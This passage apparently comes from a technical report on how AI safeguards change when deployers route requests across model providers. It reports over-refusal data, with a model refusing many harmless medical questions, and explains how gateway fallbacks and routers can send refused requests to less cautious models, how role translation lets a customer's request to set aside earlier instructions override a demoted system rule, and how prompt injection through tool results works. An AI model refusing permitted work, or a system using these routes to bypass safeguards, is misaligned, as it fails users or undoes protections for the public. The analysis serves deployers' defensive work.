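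- Anthropic requires at least 30 days for its Fable and Mythos models, including Fable 5.2, on every platform that offers them. Customers who are eligible for *zero data retention*, under which the provider stores no prompts or answers, can still have it with other Claude models.

Anthropic has temporarily exempted some eligible customers from its data retention rule. They may use Fable without retention for their own internal applications while Anthropic introduces a system that can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. The exemption covers only stored data, so the classifiers, usage policy and enforcement still apply.

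OpenAI is trying to detect patterns of misuse without keeping customers' content. Its earlier checks for zero-retention customers looked at each interaction separately, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI receives a narrowly defined safety signal instead of the customer's data. If this works as intended, a deployer will no longer have to choose between confidentiality and monitoring across requests.

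A privacy decision can change how use is monitored even when the model stays the same. For example, a deployer who wants OpenAI to store data outside the United States must first get approval for one of OpenAI's alternatives to its ordinary logs. Some of these alternatives leave investigators less to examine later.

When the supplies company moves to provider B, its record stays with provider A. B would have no record of a customer whose requests had already prompted a warning from A. If the company ran the model on its own machines, the only logs would be the ones it chose to keep.

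### The same model through a cloud platform

Renting the same model from a host changes the least, but the arrangements for Claude vary even within one host. AWS customers can buy Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic runs the service, processes the data and sets the usage limits, or use Claude in Bedrock, where AWS does all three. Two deployers who pay for Claude through AWS may therefore have different companies monitoring their traffic.

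Anthropic operates the service on Microsoft's Foundry platform, whether it runs on Microsoft's machines or Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* says that when models run on Microsoft's machines, flagged content stays there for Anthropic to review, while classifier scores and identifiers go to Anthropic's systems. On Bedrock, the retained traffic stays with AWS, so if someone split harmful requests between Bedrock and Anthropic's own API, each company would hold only part of the evidence and neither could see the whole pattern.

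These arrangements can change within months. In June, AWS told customers that Fable 5 data would leave its security boundary once they agreed to retention. InfoQ (2026) pointed out that this broke a guarantee that had helped Bedrock pass companies' legal and security reviews. Under the current rules, the data stays with AWS. A deployer that last reviewed the service in June would now have outdated information about who can read its customers' questions.

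Monitoring on Bedrock varies among OpenAI's models, as it does among Anthropic's. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only the content that a classifier flags. It exempts the open-weight gpt-oss models from this, so a deployer who switched to one of them would lose even that record.

Bedrock prevents one kind of accidental mismatch. If an account has zero retention and its software calls a model that requires retention, AWS blocks the request and returns an error. The deployer must then change the retention setting or use another model. This is safer than silently dropping either the privacy setting or the monitoring, although a gateway might treat the error as an outage and automatically switch to another model.

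Newer features may be missing on a cloud platform. Anthropic's own API can automatically retry a blocked request on another Claude model, but Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists this among the features Bedrock lacks, so the deployer has to arrange any retry. Experimental features also need support from AWS before they work on Bedrock, while they work immediately on the platform that Anthropic runs.

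Billing may also differ between platforms. Anthropic says its charges for early blocks apply on every platform, but AWS describes early blocks on one of its Bedrock services as free. One of the two documents may be out of date, and a deployer who receives many biology questions should find out which before moving.

### Trusted access for vetted customers

Some customers, such as a security firm testing a client's defences, have good reasons to make requests that a classifier would block. Providers let them apply for looser restrictions. Anthropic has a Cyber Verification Program for defensive security work and a Life Sciences Verification Program for research organisations. OpenAI has a similar cybersecurity scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, and a special access programme for the life sciences.

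According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, approval in its cyber scheme applies only to a particular person or service, organisation and project, model and product, so putting the right model name in a request is not enough to get access. To use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI classes as a critical cybersecurity risk, a customer must also list the internet addresses that its requests will come from.

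Approval may not cover the same provider's next model. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 is not available in the Cyber Verification Program, although organisations already using Opus 4.8 through the program can get Opus 5 with fewer cyber restrictions. An approved security firm that upgraded to Opus 5.5 would face more refusals.

Legitimate users who lose trusted access face more restrictions. A vetted laboratory that switches to provider B is treated as an ordinary customer until B has vetted it. If it switches to an open-weight model instead, it needs nobody's approval, and neither does anyone else who downloads the model.

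The supplies company would probably gain little from such a scheme. Anthropic's life-sciences programme is for an organisation's internal research and development, but here members of the public ask the questions. Checking that the company is a respectable business does not show whether a particular visitor to its website can be trusted.

### Adjustable content filters

Providers and hosts also offer filters for broader problems, such as hate speech and sexual content, but they disagree about whether deployers should have to turn them on. Google's *Safety settings* says the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because of the models' own safety. These filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to bypass the filters. Deployers cannot turn off other protections, which cover harms such as child exploitation,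 cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, according to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*.

Microsoft says its default filter for text models screens prompts and answers for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and blocks material of at least medium severity. The filter also checks prompts for attempts to bypass safeguards, and answers for protected text and code. Any customer may change the severity thresholds, but turning the filters off requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed" customers can apply, and Microsoft says it is not currently possible to become one.

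A deployer who moved from an OpenAI model on Microsoft's platform to Gemini on Google's API would therefore lose default screening for hate speech and violence without anyone having turned it off. The deployer could restore much of it by setting Google's filters, but only if someone knew the default had changed. The loss might barely affect the supplies company, whose main hazard is biology, but it would matter more to a company that runs a homework assistant for children.

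OpenAI handles requests for fewer restrictions case by case, and says deployers who need a less restricted service for beneficial work in the life sciences must apply for special access. The only content AWS says its abuse detection on Bedrock may block outright is apparent child sexual abuse material in images, but model providers' own classifiers, such as Anthropic's, can block other requests there.

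Coverage can vary by model even on one platform. For two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models that accept images, Microsoft filters text but not images. Microsoft also says its general guardrail covers only models "sold by Azure". Foundry customers get Claude through a marketplace, as a service operated by Anthropic, so deployers should not assume that Microsoft's filter applies to it.

Foundry also lets deployers keep a filter in place when they change models, by assigning a guardrail to an *agent* (a model that can use tools and take actions). The agent's guardrail fully overrides the underlying model's. An agent with no guardrail of its own inherits the model's, so replacing the model can also replace the filter. Microsoft still offers agent guardrails only as a preview.

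Google's cloud platform has the same default as its direct API but reports a block differently. The direct API returns an error, while the cloud platform, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*, removes the answer's text and returns a code giving the reason. An application that relied on the error to detect blocks would have to change if it moved to the cloud platform, even though both services belong to Google and run the same model.

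The cloud filters also depend on the version of the model. Google does not update the adjustable filter for a model it has already released, but may change it for the next one. Any customer can turn the filters off, but Google restricts access to the setting that blocks nothing but still returns harm scores. Those scores would help a deployer that wanted to apply its own rules to every provider's answers.

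### Safety fields lost in translation

The safeguards discussed so far depend on who runs them. Some also need information from the deployer, which a gateway may lose when it converts a request for another provider.

OpenAI asks deployers to send a *safety identifier*, a code that always stands for the same end user, with each request. The deployer usually makes it by scrambling an email address or username, so that OpenAI can recognise a returning user without learning who they are. When OpenAI is highly confident that a user has broken its rules, it can block that identifier without affecting the deployer's other customers. The identifier is optional and does not carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so deployers who use it have to send it to each one.

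Suppose provider A works like OpenAI and the supplies company sends an identifier with every question. When A has an outage, the gateway rewrites each request in B's format. What happens to the identifier depends on the gateway and on B:

1. If B has an equivalent field and the gateway knows it, the gateway can copy the identifier across.
2. If B has no equivalent, the gateway may drop the identifier and send the rest of the request.
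3. If the gateway leaves the unfamiliar field in place, B may reject the request or ignore the field.

Dropping the field is convenient because the customer still gets an answer, but nobody may notice the loss. Anthropic's compatibility layer, for example, silently ignores some fields. The title of a thread on Google's developer forum suggests that Gemini's safety settings were still not working through Google's OpenAI-compatible interface in late 2025. That is only one user's complaint, but such faults are likely when one company's format has no place for another's controls.

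Without an identifier, a provider sees all of the company's customers as one account, so it may have to either tolerate a misuser or punish everyone. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, if suspicious activity passes a threshold and the deployer sends no identifiers, the whole organisation may temporarily lose access. With identifiers, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review. Losing the identifier field can therefore weaken monitoring and cut off innocent customers.

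Routing requests across providers makes patterns of misuse harder to see, even when each provider receives every user identifier. Suppose one visitor sends 300 variations of a hazardous question, and the company's router splits them evenly among three providers, so each sees 100. If each provider investigates a user after, hypothetically, 150 suspicious requests, none will investigate this visitor, although a single provider receiving all 300 would have done so halfway through. If the identifiers are also missing, each provider can't easily tell which requests in the company's traffic came from this visitor. The same problem affects any safeguard that relies on counting, since providers do not normally see one another's logs.

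A gateway can also lose information from the provider's response. Anthropic reports a classifier block as a successful response, the direct Gemini API reports a filter block as an error, and OpenAI uses an error code, cyber_policy, that can arrive in the middle of an answer. If the gateway converts all of these into one general failure, the deployer can't tell whether a server broke down or a customer asked for malware.

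Only the supplies company can then connect the requests, because it knows which visitor asked each question and where the router sent it. Anthropic advises customers on Foundry to keep at least 30 days of their own activity logs. A deployer that uses several providers needs such logs even more. They need to identify each visitor by the same code across all providers, so that the deployer can recognise someone who has already triggered blocks at another provider.

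## What happens to a refusal when another model can be tried?

The supplies company added provider B's model so that customers would still get answers when provider A's service was down. A gateway can also switch to B's model when A's model refuses a question. The customer sees B's answer and usually never learns that A refused. The switch corrects a mistake if the question was about saponin, but it undoes A's safeguard if the question was about making a dangerous microbe.

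### Refusals as faults

OpenRouter's reliability guide lists four common reasons a request fails: an outage, a rate limit (a cap on how many requests a customer may send), a prompt that is too long for the model, and a refusal by content moderation. Sending the request to another company that runs the same model can get around an outage. For a moderation refusal, the guide suggests to "try an unfiltered model". This makes sense if the aim is to answer every request, but it treats a safety decision as a technical failure.

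According to OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks*, once the deployer has listed a second model, any error, including a moderation flag, can trigger a switch to it by default. OpenRouter's *Errors and debugging* explains that the gateway can also try another model when a provider reports a refusal as a success, as Anthropic does, if no output has reached the application.

Providers word their content-policy refusals differently, so LiteLLM converts these errors into one common type. A deployer can list fallback models for that type, separate from the list for outages. One documented use is switching from an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud to Claude after such an error.

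A refusal written as ordinary text normally doesn't trigger a switch to another model, because nothing marks it as an error. OpenRouter tells deployers to check for unsatisfactory answers themselves. An older LiteLLM page shows that deployers can have such replies counted as failures too, and one example's title mentions falling back to an "uncensored model".

When Fable 5 returned in July with a stricter classifier, Vercel, a web-hosting company with its own gateway, warned customers that routine coding might trigger the classifier. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) advised them to list other models as fallbacks so that they would still get answers. Both models in Zheng's example were Claude models. An example in Vercel's *Model Fallbacks* goes from Fable 5 to Opus 5 and then to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, where Anthropic's safeguards no longer apply.

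Software can get past a safety block by accident, even without a second model. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, recorded 43 trials in which OpenAI's safety checks flagged the work of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's coding tool reconnects when a connection drops, and 25 of the 43 trials resumed and finished. By contrast, a cybersecurity block on Claude Opus 5 ended all 38 trials in which it appeared. The agents were doing research tasks, so resuming probably did no harm.

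### Anthropic's own fallback

Anthropic also lets deployers retry refused requests, under narrower rules. Only a block by one of its classifiers triggers a retry, and the deployer receives outages and rate limits as ordinary errors. The deployer can name up to three fallback models, all of which must be Claude models that Anthropic permits for the model that refused. *Fallbacks*, the guide to a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5.

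The deployer can instead let Anthropic choose the fallback model based on the reason for the refusal. In Anthropic's own apps, blocked biology questions to Fable 5 currently go to Opus 5 and blocked offensive cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Some refusals are final. For example, Anthropic recommends no fallback when someone tries to extract a model's internal reasoning.

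| | LiteLLM | OpenRouter | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can trigger a switch | Any error, with a separate list for content-policy errors | Any error, including a moderation flag | A classifier block only |
| Which models can answer next | Any the deployer lists | Any the deployer lists | Claude models that Anthropic permits |
| What the record contains | The model requested, the model that answered and the number of attempts | The model that answered | Both models and usually the category of refusal |

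A deployer who wants to know how often a second model overrides a refusal needs records that show it. LiteLLM's log shows that a fallback happened, but the fields it adds for this purpose don't give the reason, so a refusal can't be distinguished from an outage in those fields. Anthropic's response marks where one model took over from another. Its apps also show the user a notice of the switch, but deployers using the API decide what their customers see.

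If the permitted fallback model is overloaded, Anthropic returns the original refusal. After a successful switch, it sends later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids paying for a refusal on every turn. Developers have to turn this fallback behavior on. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,945 refusals through the API, all with Fable 5 named as the model.

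Anthropic's rules cover only its own retry service. On Bedrock the deployer sends the retry, and AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* explains that the deployer gets a credit for reprocessing the conversation only if the second model is a valid fallback. A deployer who gives up the credit can send the refused request to any company's model. OpenRouter accepts requests that contain Anthropic's fallback setting but handles them under its own rules, so the setting also triggers a fallback after outages and rate limits.

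### The arithmetic of a second try

Suppose A's service refuses 95% of harmful requests, B's refuses 80%, and the gateway passes every refusal by A to B. Out of 100 harmful requests:

1. A answers 5 and refuses 95.
2. The gateway sends those 95 to B.
3. B refuses 80% of them and answers the other 19.
4. Users receive 5 + 19 = 24 harmful answers.

The pair therefore answers 24% of harmful requests, compared with 5% for A alone and 20% for B alone. The third step assumes that the refusals are *independent*, which means that A's refusal of a request makes B no more or less likely to refuse it. In that case:

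chance of an answer = 1 − (0.95 × 0.80) = 0.24

In practice, the two models' refusals are probably correlated. Both may refuse a blunt request for a weapon, and both may answer a well-disguised one. But this barely changes the result. B would answer 20 of the 100 requests if it received them all, and the pair answers all of those 20 because B receives any that A refuses. The pair therefore answers at least 20% of requests, and at most 25%, if none of the 5 that A answers are among B's 20.

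The argument also applies to longer chains of models. If every refusal sends the request to the next model, any request that at least one model would answer gets an answer, so the chain is at least as permissive as its most permissive member. The order of the models affects the cost and quality of the answer but not whether the user gets one, so putting the strictest model first offers no protection.

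SecureBio's November refusal rates for hazardous biology prompts were about 99% for Opus 5.5 and 80% for Grok 4.7. If a deployer sent every prompt that one model refused to the other, the two together would answer between 20% and 21% of those prompts, compared with about 1% for Opus 5.5 alone. The deployer would in effect have only Grok's safeguards for hazardous biology.

Other pairs could differ even more. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested recent models on eight dangerous scenarios for AI agents through OpenRouter. One model refused all eight, while the least cautious of those that completed the test refused three. A chain that included the least cautious model would go ahead in at least five of the eight scenarios, whichever other models it contained. Eight scenarios are too few to rank models precisely, but the gap is large. The paper also warns that a deployer cannot select for safety by price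 alone.

Fallback reduces wrongful refusals of harmless requests for the same reason that it lets more harmful requests through, which is that the pair refuses a request only if both models refuse it. If model A wrongly refuses 10% of harmless requests and model B wrongly refuses 5%, the pair refuses 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of them when refusals are independent. Overlap matters more here, because if A also refuses every harmless request that B refuses, the pair still wrongly refuses 5%.

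If the second model refuses far less often than the first, it will answer most of the harmless requests the first refuses, however much their refusals overlap. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 29 models on harmless requests that look dangerous. GPT-4.5 refused more than half of them and DeepSeek-R1 about 12%. Even if GPT-4.5 had refused everything that DeepSeek-R1 refused, DeepSeek-R1 would still have answered at least three-quarters of the requests GPT-4.5 refused. Both models date from early 2025, and the researchers kept only requests that at least one model had refused, so the figures for everyday questions could be quite different.

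### A month at the supplies company

Suppose the company's assistant receives 10,000 questions a month, of which 10 are harmful, and A's service is down 1% of the time. The table gives averages based on the same refusal rates, and its last row assumes that refusals are independent.

| Arrangement | Harmless questions wrongly refused | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| A alone, ignoring outages | 999 | 0.5 |
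| B alone | About 500 | 2 |
| A, with B only during outages | About 994 | About 0.5 |
| A, with B during outages and after every refusal | About 50 | 2.4 |

Using B only during outages adds almost no risk, because B then handles just 1% of the traffic. The share of harmful requests answered rises from 5% to 5.15%. Nearly all the extra risk comes from sending B the requests that A refuses. A deployer can therefore get most of the resilience benefit without overriding refusals, provided that its gateway can distinguish outages from refusals.

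Sending refused questions to another model gives about 950 more customers a useful answer each month. It also produces about two more harmful answers a month, or 23 a year. These numbers depend on the assumed refusal rates and share of harmful questions, which a real company would have to estimate from its own logs.

The protection lost when a gateway can try another model depends on which refusals trigger the fallback. Suppose provider A receives 100 harmful requests. Its classifiers block 60, its model refuses another 35 in ordinary text, and it answers the remaining 5. If the gateway sends all 95 refused requests to provider B, and B answers 20% of them, the two providers together answer 24 of the 100. If only classifier blocks trigger the fallback, B receives 60 requests and answers 12, for a total of 17. A provider that relies heavily on classifiers can therefore lose more protection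 to a gateway than one whose models refuse in their own words.

### When a second try is justified

The best argument for fallback is that many refusals are mistakes. In July, Okonkwo and colleagues gave Fable 5 standard medical test questions. It refused 17.4% of the questions in MedQA, which resemble those in American medical licensing exams, and 20.0% of those in PubMedQA, which are about published abstracts. Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any of the text tests.

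Fable 5 refused 222 MedQA questions, at least 179 of which all three other models answered correctly. This minimum follows from the paper's totals. Fable 5 missed 215 questions that the others all got right, but it gave only 36 wrong answers on the whole test, so at least 179 of those misses were refusals. Falling back to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 refused would have raised the score from 79.7% to at least 93.8%.

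Rewording the prompt was much less effective than changing models. In RareBench, a model suggests diagnoses from a list of a patient's symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases. When the researchers retried the refused cases with a more neutral prompt, it still refused 1,011. Opus 4.8 attempted every case and put the right disease first in 27.4% of them.

Other testers saw the same effect. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI, a company that tests models. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 answered the ones Fable 5 had refused, and 55.56% when the refusals counted as failures.

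Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August, so a deployer who uses Fable 5 today has less to gain from trying another model. But Opus 5.5 still refuses many harmless biology questions.

When harmful questions are rare, most refusals are mistaken, even if the service is fairly accurate. In the company's example, A refuses 999 harmless questions and about 10 harmful ones, so 99% of its refusals are mistaken. If attackers found the assistant and sent half of its traffic, about 90% of A's refusals would be correct, and passing the refused questions to B would mostly help the attackers.

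Whether fallback does more good than harm also depends on how serious the harm is. In the company's case, fallback produces about 500 extra harmless answers for every extra harmful one, so the good outweighs the harm if a harmful answer does less than about 500 times as much damage as a harmless answer does good. That is plausible for an insulting joke, but not for real help spreading a disease. The company also bears only part of the damage, so fallback may look better to the company than it is for everyone else.

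A second argument for fallback is that a weaker model is less useful to someone trying to cause harm, which is why Anthropic lets other Claude models answer some of the requests that Fable 5 refuses. The argument holds only when the fallback model is clearly less capable in the area that prompted the refusal. A model can be weaker overall but just as good at biology, and deployers who choose fallback models for reliability or price have no particular reason to check for this.

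A weaker fallback model may still benefit from the stronger model's work. If Anthropic's classifier stops a streamed answer partway through, the fallback model receives the text written so far and continues it. The user has already seen that text, so the larger risk is that the weaker model completes an answer it could not have started. Anthropic's safeguards still apply to the fallback model, but a deployer who builds a similar handover to another company's model would have to rely on that company's safeguards.

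Defenders of fallback can also point out that the second model has its own safeguards. Anthropic says this of its Opus models, which may block a request that Fable 5 has passed to them. This is a good reason to prefer a fallback model with strong protections over one that answers everything. In the example, B's safeguards stop 76 of the 95 harmful requests that A refuses. The other 19 get through, and no safeguard at B can reduce the pair's total below the 5% of harmful requests that A answers itself. The argument doesn't apply to an open-weight model that someone has trained not to refuse and that runs without filters.

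Fallback may also weaken the deterrent that Anthropic created by charging for some early refusals. OpenRouter advertises that if a request fails at three providers before succeeding, the customer pays only for the successful answer. If it applies that policy to the refusals Anthropic charges for, people who probe the classifiers through OpenRouter will not pay for those refusals.

These arguments support fallback for some kinds of refusal more than others. A homework assistant could reasonably try another well-protected model after a refusal about a violent episode in history. The supplies company has a weaker case for sending blocked biology questions to B, because a mistake there could be disastrous and B's model may be as capable as A's. It could use B during outages and let refusals about biology stand, although more customers would then get no answer.

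### Routers that choose before any refusal

A router that picks a model for each request can affect safety even when no model refuses. If it sends a harmful question directly to B, A's safeguards never apply.

Suppose the company's router sends 70% of all questions to B because B is cheaper, and never retries a refusal with the other model. If the routing doesn't depend on whether a question is harmful, the product answers 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 20% = 15.5% of harmful requests. That is less than the 24% it answers when every refusal is retried, but about three times the 5% that A answers alone. If the router sends a larger share of harmful questions to B, the figure moves closer to 20%.

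Most routers ignore safety. According to the survey in *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), they differ mainly in how they predict the quality and cost of each model's answer, and they judge each question separately. Such a router would therefore have little to detect if a person split a harmful project into several innocent-looking questions. Researchers have studied safety-aware routing as a separate topic. One system, SafeRoute, sends easy cases to a small safety classifier and hard ones to a larger classifier. This saves money on screening, but SafeRoute does not choose the model that answers.

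In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested how three ordinary open-source routers handle harmful requests. Each router chooses between a strong, expensive model and a weak, cheap one. The routers were trained on about 200,000 comparisons of two answers, some judged by people and others by GPT-4. For each request, a router estimates how likely the strong model is to give the better answer, and sends the request to that model only if the likelihood is high enough.

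The researchers gave these routers 50 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a standard collection, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral-7B as the weak one. The three routers sent 4%, 8% and 48% of the prompts to GPT-4o. A router that chose at random would have sent about half. The same routers sent nearly every simple coding and arithmetic question to GPT-4o, although Mistral-7B could have answered them just as well.

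GPT-4o answered none of the harmful prompts in their plain form, while Mistral-7B answered all of them. The router sent 4% of the plain prompts to GPT-4o, so a product that used the router would have answered about 96% of them. However, GPT-4o answered 60% of the prompts when the researchers rewrote them with persuasive arguments.

A likely explanation is that judges prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. The cautious model would then lose on harmful requests in the training data, and the router would learn to avoid it. Kassem and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they found that 45 of 48 harmful prompts sent to the weak model closely resembled examples in the training data. They warn that someone could exploit such data to plant a hidden weakness in a router.

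This is an early result, and Mistral-7B is an unusually compliant model. If the same router had to choose between A and B, the system would answer about 19% of harmful requests, since B refuses most of them. The researchers also tested two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock. One sent 69.3% of the harmful prompts to the larger of two Llama models. The other sent 10% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the rest to the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Each router chose only among one developer's models, which limits how much the safeguards can change.

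Users' wording can influence which model a router chooses. When Kassem and colleagues added mathematical or coding terms to requests about other subjects, the router they tested switched from the weak model to the strong one 98% of the time. They did not test whether an attacker could push requests the other way, towards the less cautious model.

### Routers built for safety

A router can also try to send each request to the model least likely to give a harmful answer. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examined how researchers evaluate such routers. It found that some comparisons unfairly favor the alternative to routing, but that routing brings little benefit even when the comparison is fair.

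The natural alternative to a safety router is to use the safest single model for everything. In one major routing benchmark, researchers choose that model using the same test questions they then score it on. A deployer cannot do this, because it has to choose a model before its customers ask anything. Choosing this way gives the single model an unfair advantage, which is small when the test questions resemble earlier ones but grows under *distribution shift*, when the test questions come from categories absent from the earlier ones.

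Bhatti and Vaddina measured the effect on 393 harmful requests and 44 models from HELM Safety, a public set of test results. They held back whole categories of harm, then compared a model chosen with hindsight, a model chosen using results from the other categories, and a router trained on those results. The table shows the average share of requests that led to a harmful answer.

| Models available | Best model, chosen with hindsight | Best model, chosen in advance | Router |
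|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

With all 44 models, the router looks 8.2 percentage points worse than the single model chosen with hindsight, but 3.1 points better than the single model a deployer could actually have chosen. The gap between those two single-model choices was much smaller, at most about 3 points, when the researchers split the requests at random, with the same categories on both sides.

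The fairer comparison does not show that routing is a strong safeguard. The median difference between the router and the model chosen in advance was zero. In 82% to 91% of the combinations tested, the router sent every new request to that model, so the company would have paid for a router that used only one model.

The results also matter for choosing a fallback model, because a model that does best on known kinds of harm may do much worse on others. If the supplies company chose B for its results on hate speech and malware, it would still know little about how B handles biology. Choosing the safest model has a drawback too. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the model with the lowest rate of harm refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. Such refusals lead deployers to add a fallback in the first place.

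Routing helps even less when an attack arrives after the router has chosen a model. In AgentDojo, a test of AI agents, attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads while it works. Bhatti and Vaddina calculate that even a perfect router would reduce harm by at most two percentage points if it had to choose before the agent read anything.

The agent then has to recognise the attack itself. On a different set of tests, an attacker who knew it faced GPT-5.4 could choose wording that lowered the model's recognition rate by 19.6 points. Bhatti and Vaddina used logged runs to simulate a system in which a second model took over whenever the first raised no alarm. The same attack increased estimated harm with some second models and reduced it with others.

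## Do system prompts and instruction priorities work the same on another model?

The supplies company wrote the rule "never give dosing for hazardous agents" into its system prompt, and the gateway sends that prompt to B's model as well as A's. But the rule only helps if the model still follows it when a customer pushes for a dose, and each developer trains its own models on what to do in such a conflict.

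### Whose instructions win

A model reads the deployer's rules, the customer's messages and any text its tools have fetched as one long sequence. Any of these can contain instructions, which may conflict. Developers therefore train models on an *instruction hierarchy*, an order of priority that determines which instructions the model should follow. In an example from *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, so the model should refuse.

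The earliest version, from 2024, ranked the provider's instructions first, then the user's, then text returned by tools. OpenAI later added a level for the deployer, between the provider and the user. Tool text comes last because anyone may have written it. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or product description the model will read, which security researchers call *prompt injection*.

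Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy as a way of narrowing down the acceptable answers, one level at a time. Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the answers that the higher levels still allow, and Cᵢ the answers that satisfy the next level's instructions. Then:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one answer is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The company's rule forbids answers that contain a dose. If a customer asks for a reply in French, the model can follow both instructions and should do so. If the customer demands the dose, the model can't follow both, so it should ignore the customer's demand.

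Models follow instruction priorities only approximately. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the task into three steps: finding the relevant instructions, deciding which ones still apply, and writing an answer that fits them. A model told not to give doses could get the first two steps right and still include one in its answer.

To train the hierarchy, Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used a contest between two models:

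1. Each task starts with a high-priority rule that is easy to follow, such as including a certain word, and a short program that checks whether an answer obeys it.
2. An attacking model writes a lower-priority message meant to make the other model break the rule. It tries the message out, sees the result and revises it.
3. The model in training answers the final message several times. The program scores the answers, and training reinforces the ones that obeyed the rule.

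Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, so a model that refuses everything scores badly.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank messages

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. No message can override root rules, which cover matters such as catastrophic risks. Only OpenAI can issue system-level instructions, so a deployer's instructions rank one level lower, as developer instructions. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. Tool output has no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it some.

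Anthropic uses the word "system" differently. According to its *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, Claude treats a system message as coming from the deployer and a user message as coming from the end user, and the system message takes priority if they conflict. Under both schemes, the supplies company's own rules outrank its customers' requests, which is the main point for the company.

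The details differ more between providers. Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even when they come from the deployer. Commands like "ignore what the user said" are therefore less effective, and Anthropic advises deployers to state facts instead in messages they add during a conversation. Such commands, if written for another provider's model, might work less reliably on Claude.

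Much of a provider's hierarchy never appears in the request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a fixed safety rule should override a user's request for help making a bomb, while a user's request to be insulted for fun should generally override a default against abuse. The deployer doesn't have to write either rule, so a gateway has neither to forward to another model. If the supplies company kept its prompt short because A's defaults covered most situations, it may need a longer prompt for B.

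### When the new model has no matching role

A gateway that converts a conversation has to fit one provider's roles to another's. The result depends on what the new model accepts.

| What the new model accepts | What can happen to the deployer's rule | Its rank afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A role for the deployer's instructions | The gateway copies the rule into that role | The deployer's |
| One system message, at the start | The gateway merges all system and developer messages | The deployer's, but any ranking within the merged text is lost |
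| No system role | The gateway puts the rule in the first user message | The customer's |
| No system messages later in the conversation | The application leaves out a rule added later | None |

Anthropic's compatibility layer does the merging described in the second row. It moves system and developer messages to the start and joins them with a line break, so the prompt Claude receives doesn't show which had the higher rank in the original format.

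The third row applies to some open-weight models. *System Prompts in LLMs and Their Treatment* (2025), a set of university course notes, reports that many open-weight models, including versions of Mistral's, lack a system role, and recommends putting system instructions in the first user message. The notes date from January 2025, so a deployer should check the model it plans to use.

The case in the last row can occur even between Claude models. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* lists support for system messages partway through a conversation on Claude Opus 4.8 and the Claude 5 family, while older models take system instructions only at the start. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* warns that a router or fallback can pick a model that doesn't accept these messages, and tells deployers to leave them out of that model's requests. The conversation can then continue, but the new model doesn't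 receive the rules in those messages, so safety rules belong in the opening system prompt.

Translation can also give text a higher priority than it had. In Anthropic's API, tool results travel inside user messages, in marked blocks. If a gateway turned those blocks into plain text, a product description written by an outside seller would look like something the customer had typed, and any instructions hidden in it would gain the customer's authority.

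### The dosing rule during an outage

Suppose provider A uses OpenAI's instruction priority levels, and provider B's model is open-weight and has no system role. A customer asks how much of a toxic reagent would harm a person.

1. The rule reaches A's model as a developer instruction. The model declines to give a dose.
2. A's service goes down. The gateway moves the rule to the top of the customer's first message and sends the whole conversation to B.
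3. The customer claims to be a safety officer and asks the assistant to set its earlier instructions aside. The rule and this request now have the same rank.
4. B's model gives the dose. The gateway records a successful fallback.

The third step could go wrong even with a well-trained model. Under OpenAI's specification, a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. A model trained on a similar principle would be right to accept the customer's request, because nothing marks the first instruction as the company's.

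The system reports no error, because the gateway delivered the rule and B's model returned an ordinary answer. B's training might still prevent the worst outcomes, such as help with a biological weapon. The company's rule matters most for substances that a provider leaves to the deployer's judgement, such as a poisonous but widely sold reagent.

A model that has a system role can also ignore a rule because of where the rule appears. Suppose the company's application adds the dosing rule only when a catalogue search returns a hazardous product, so the rule comes right after a tool result. Anthropic trains Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to resist prompt injection through tool results, and warns that they can mistake a system message in that position for untrusted text and ignore it. The same placement works on most other Claude models that accept system messages there.

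### How much obedience varies

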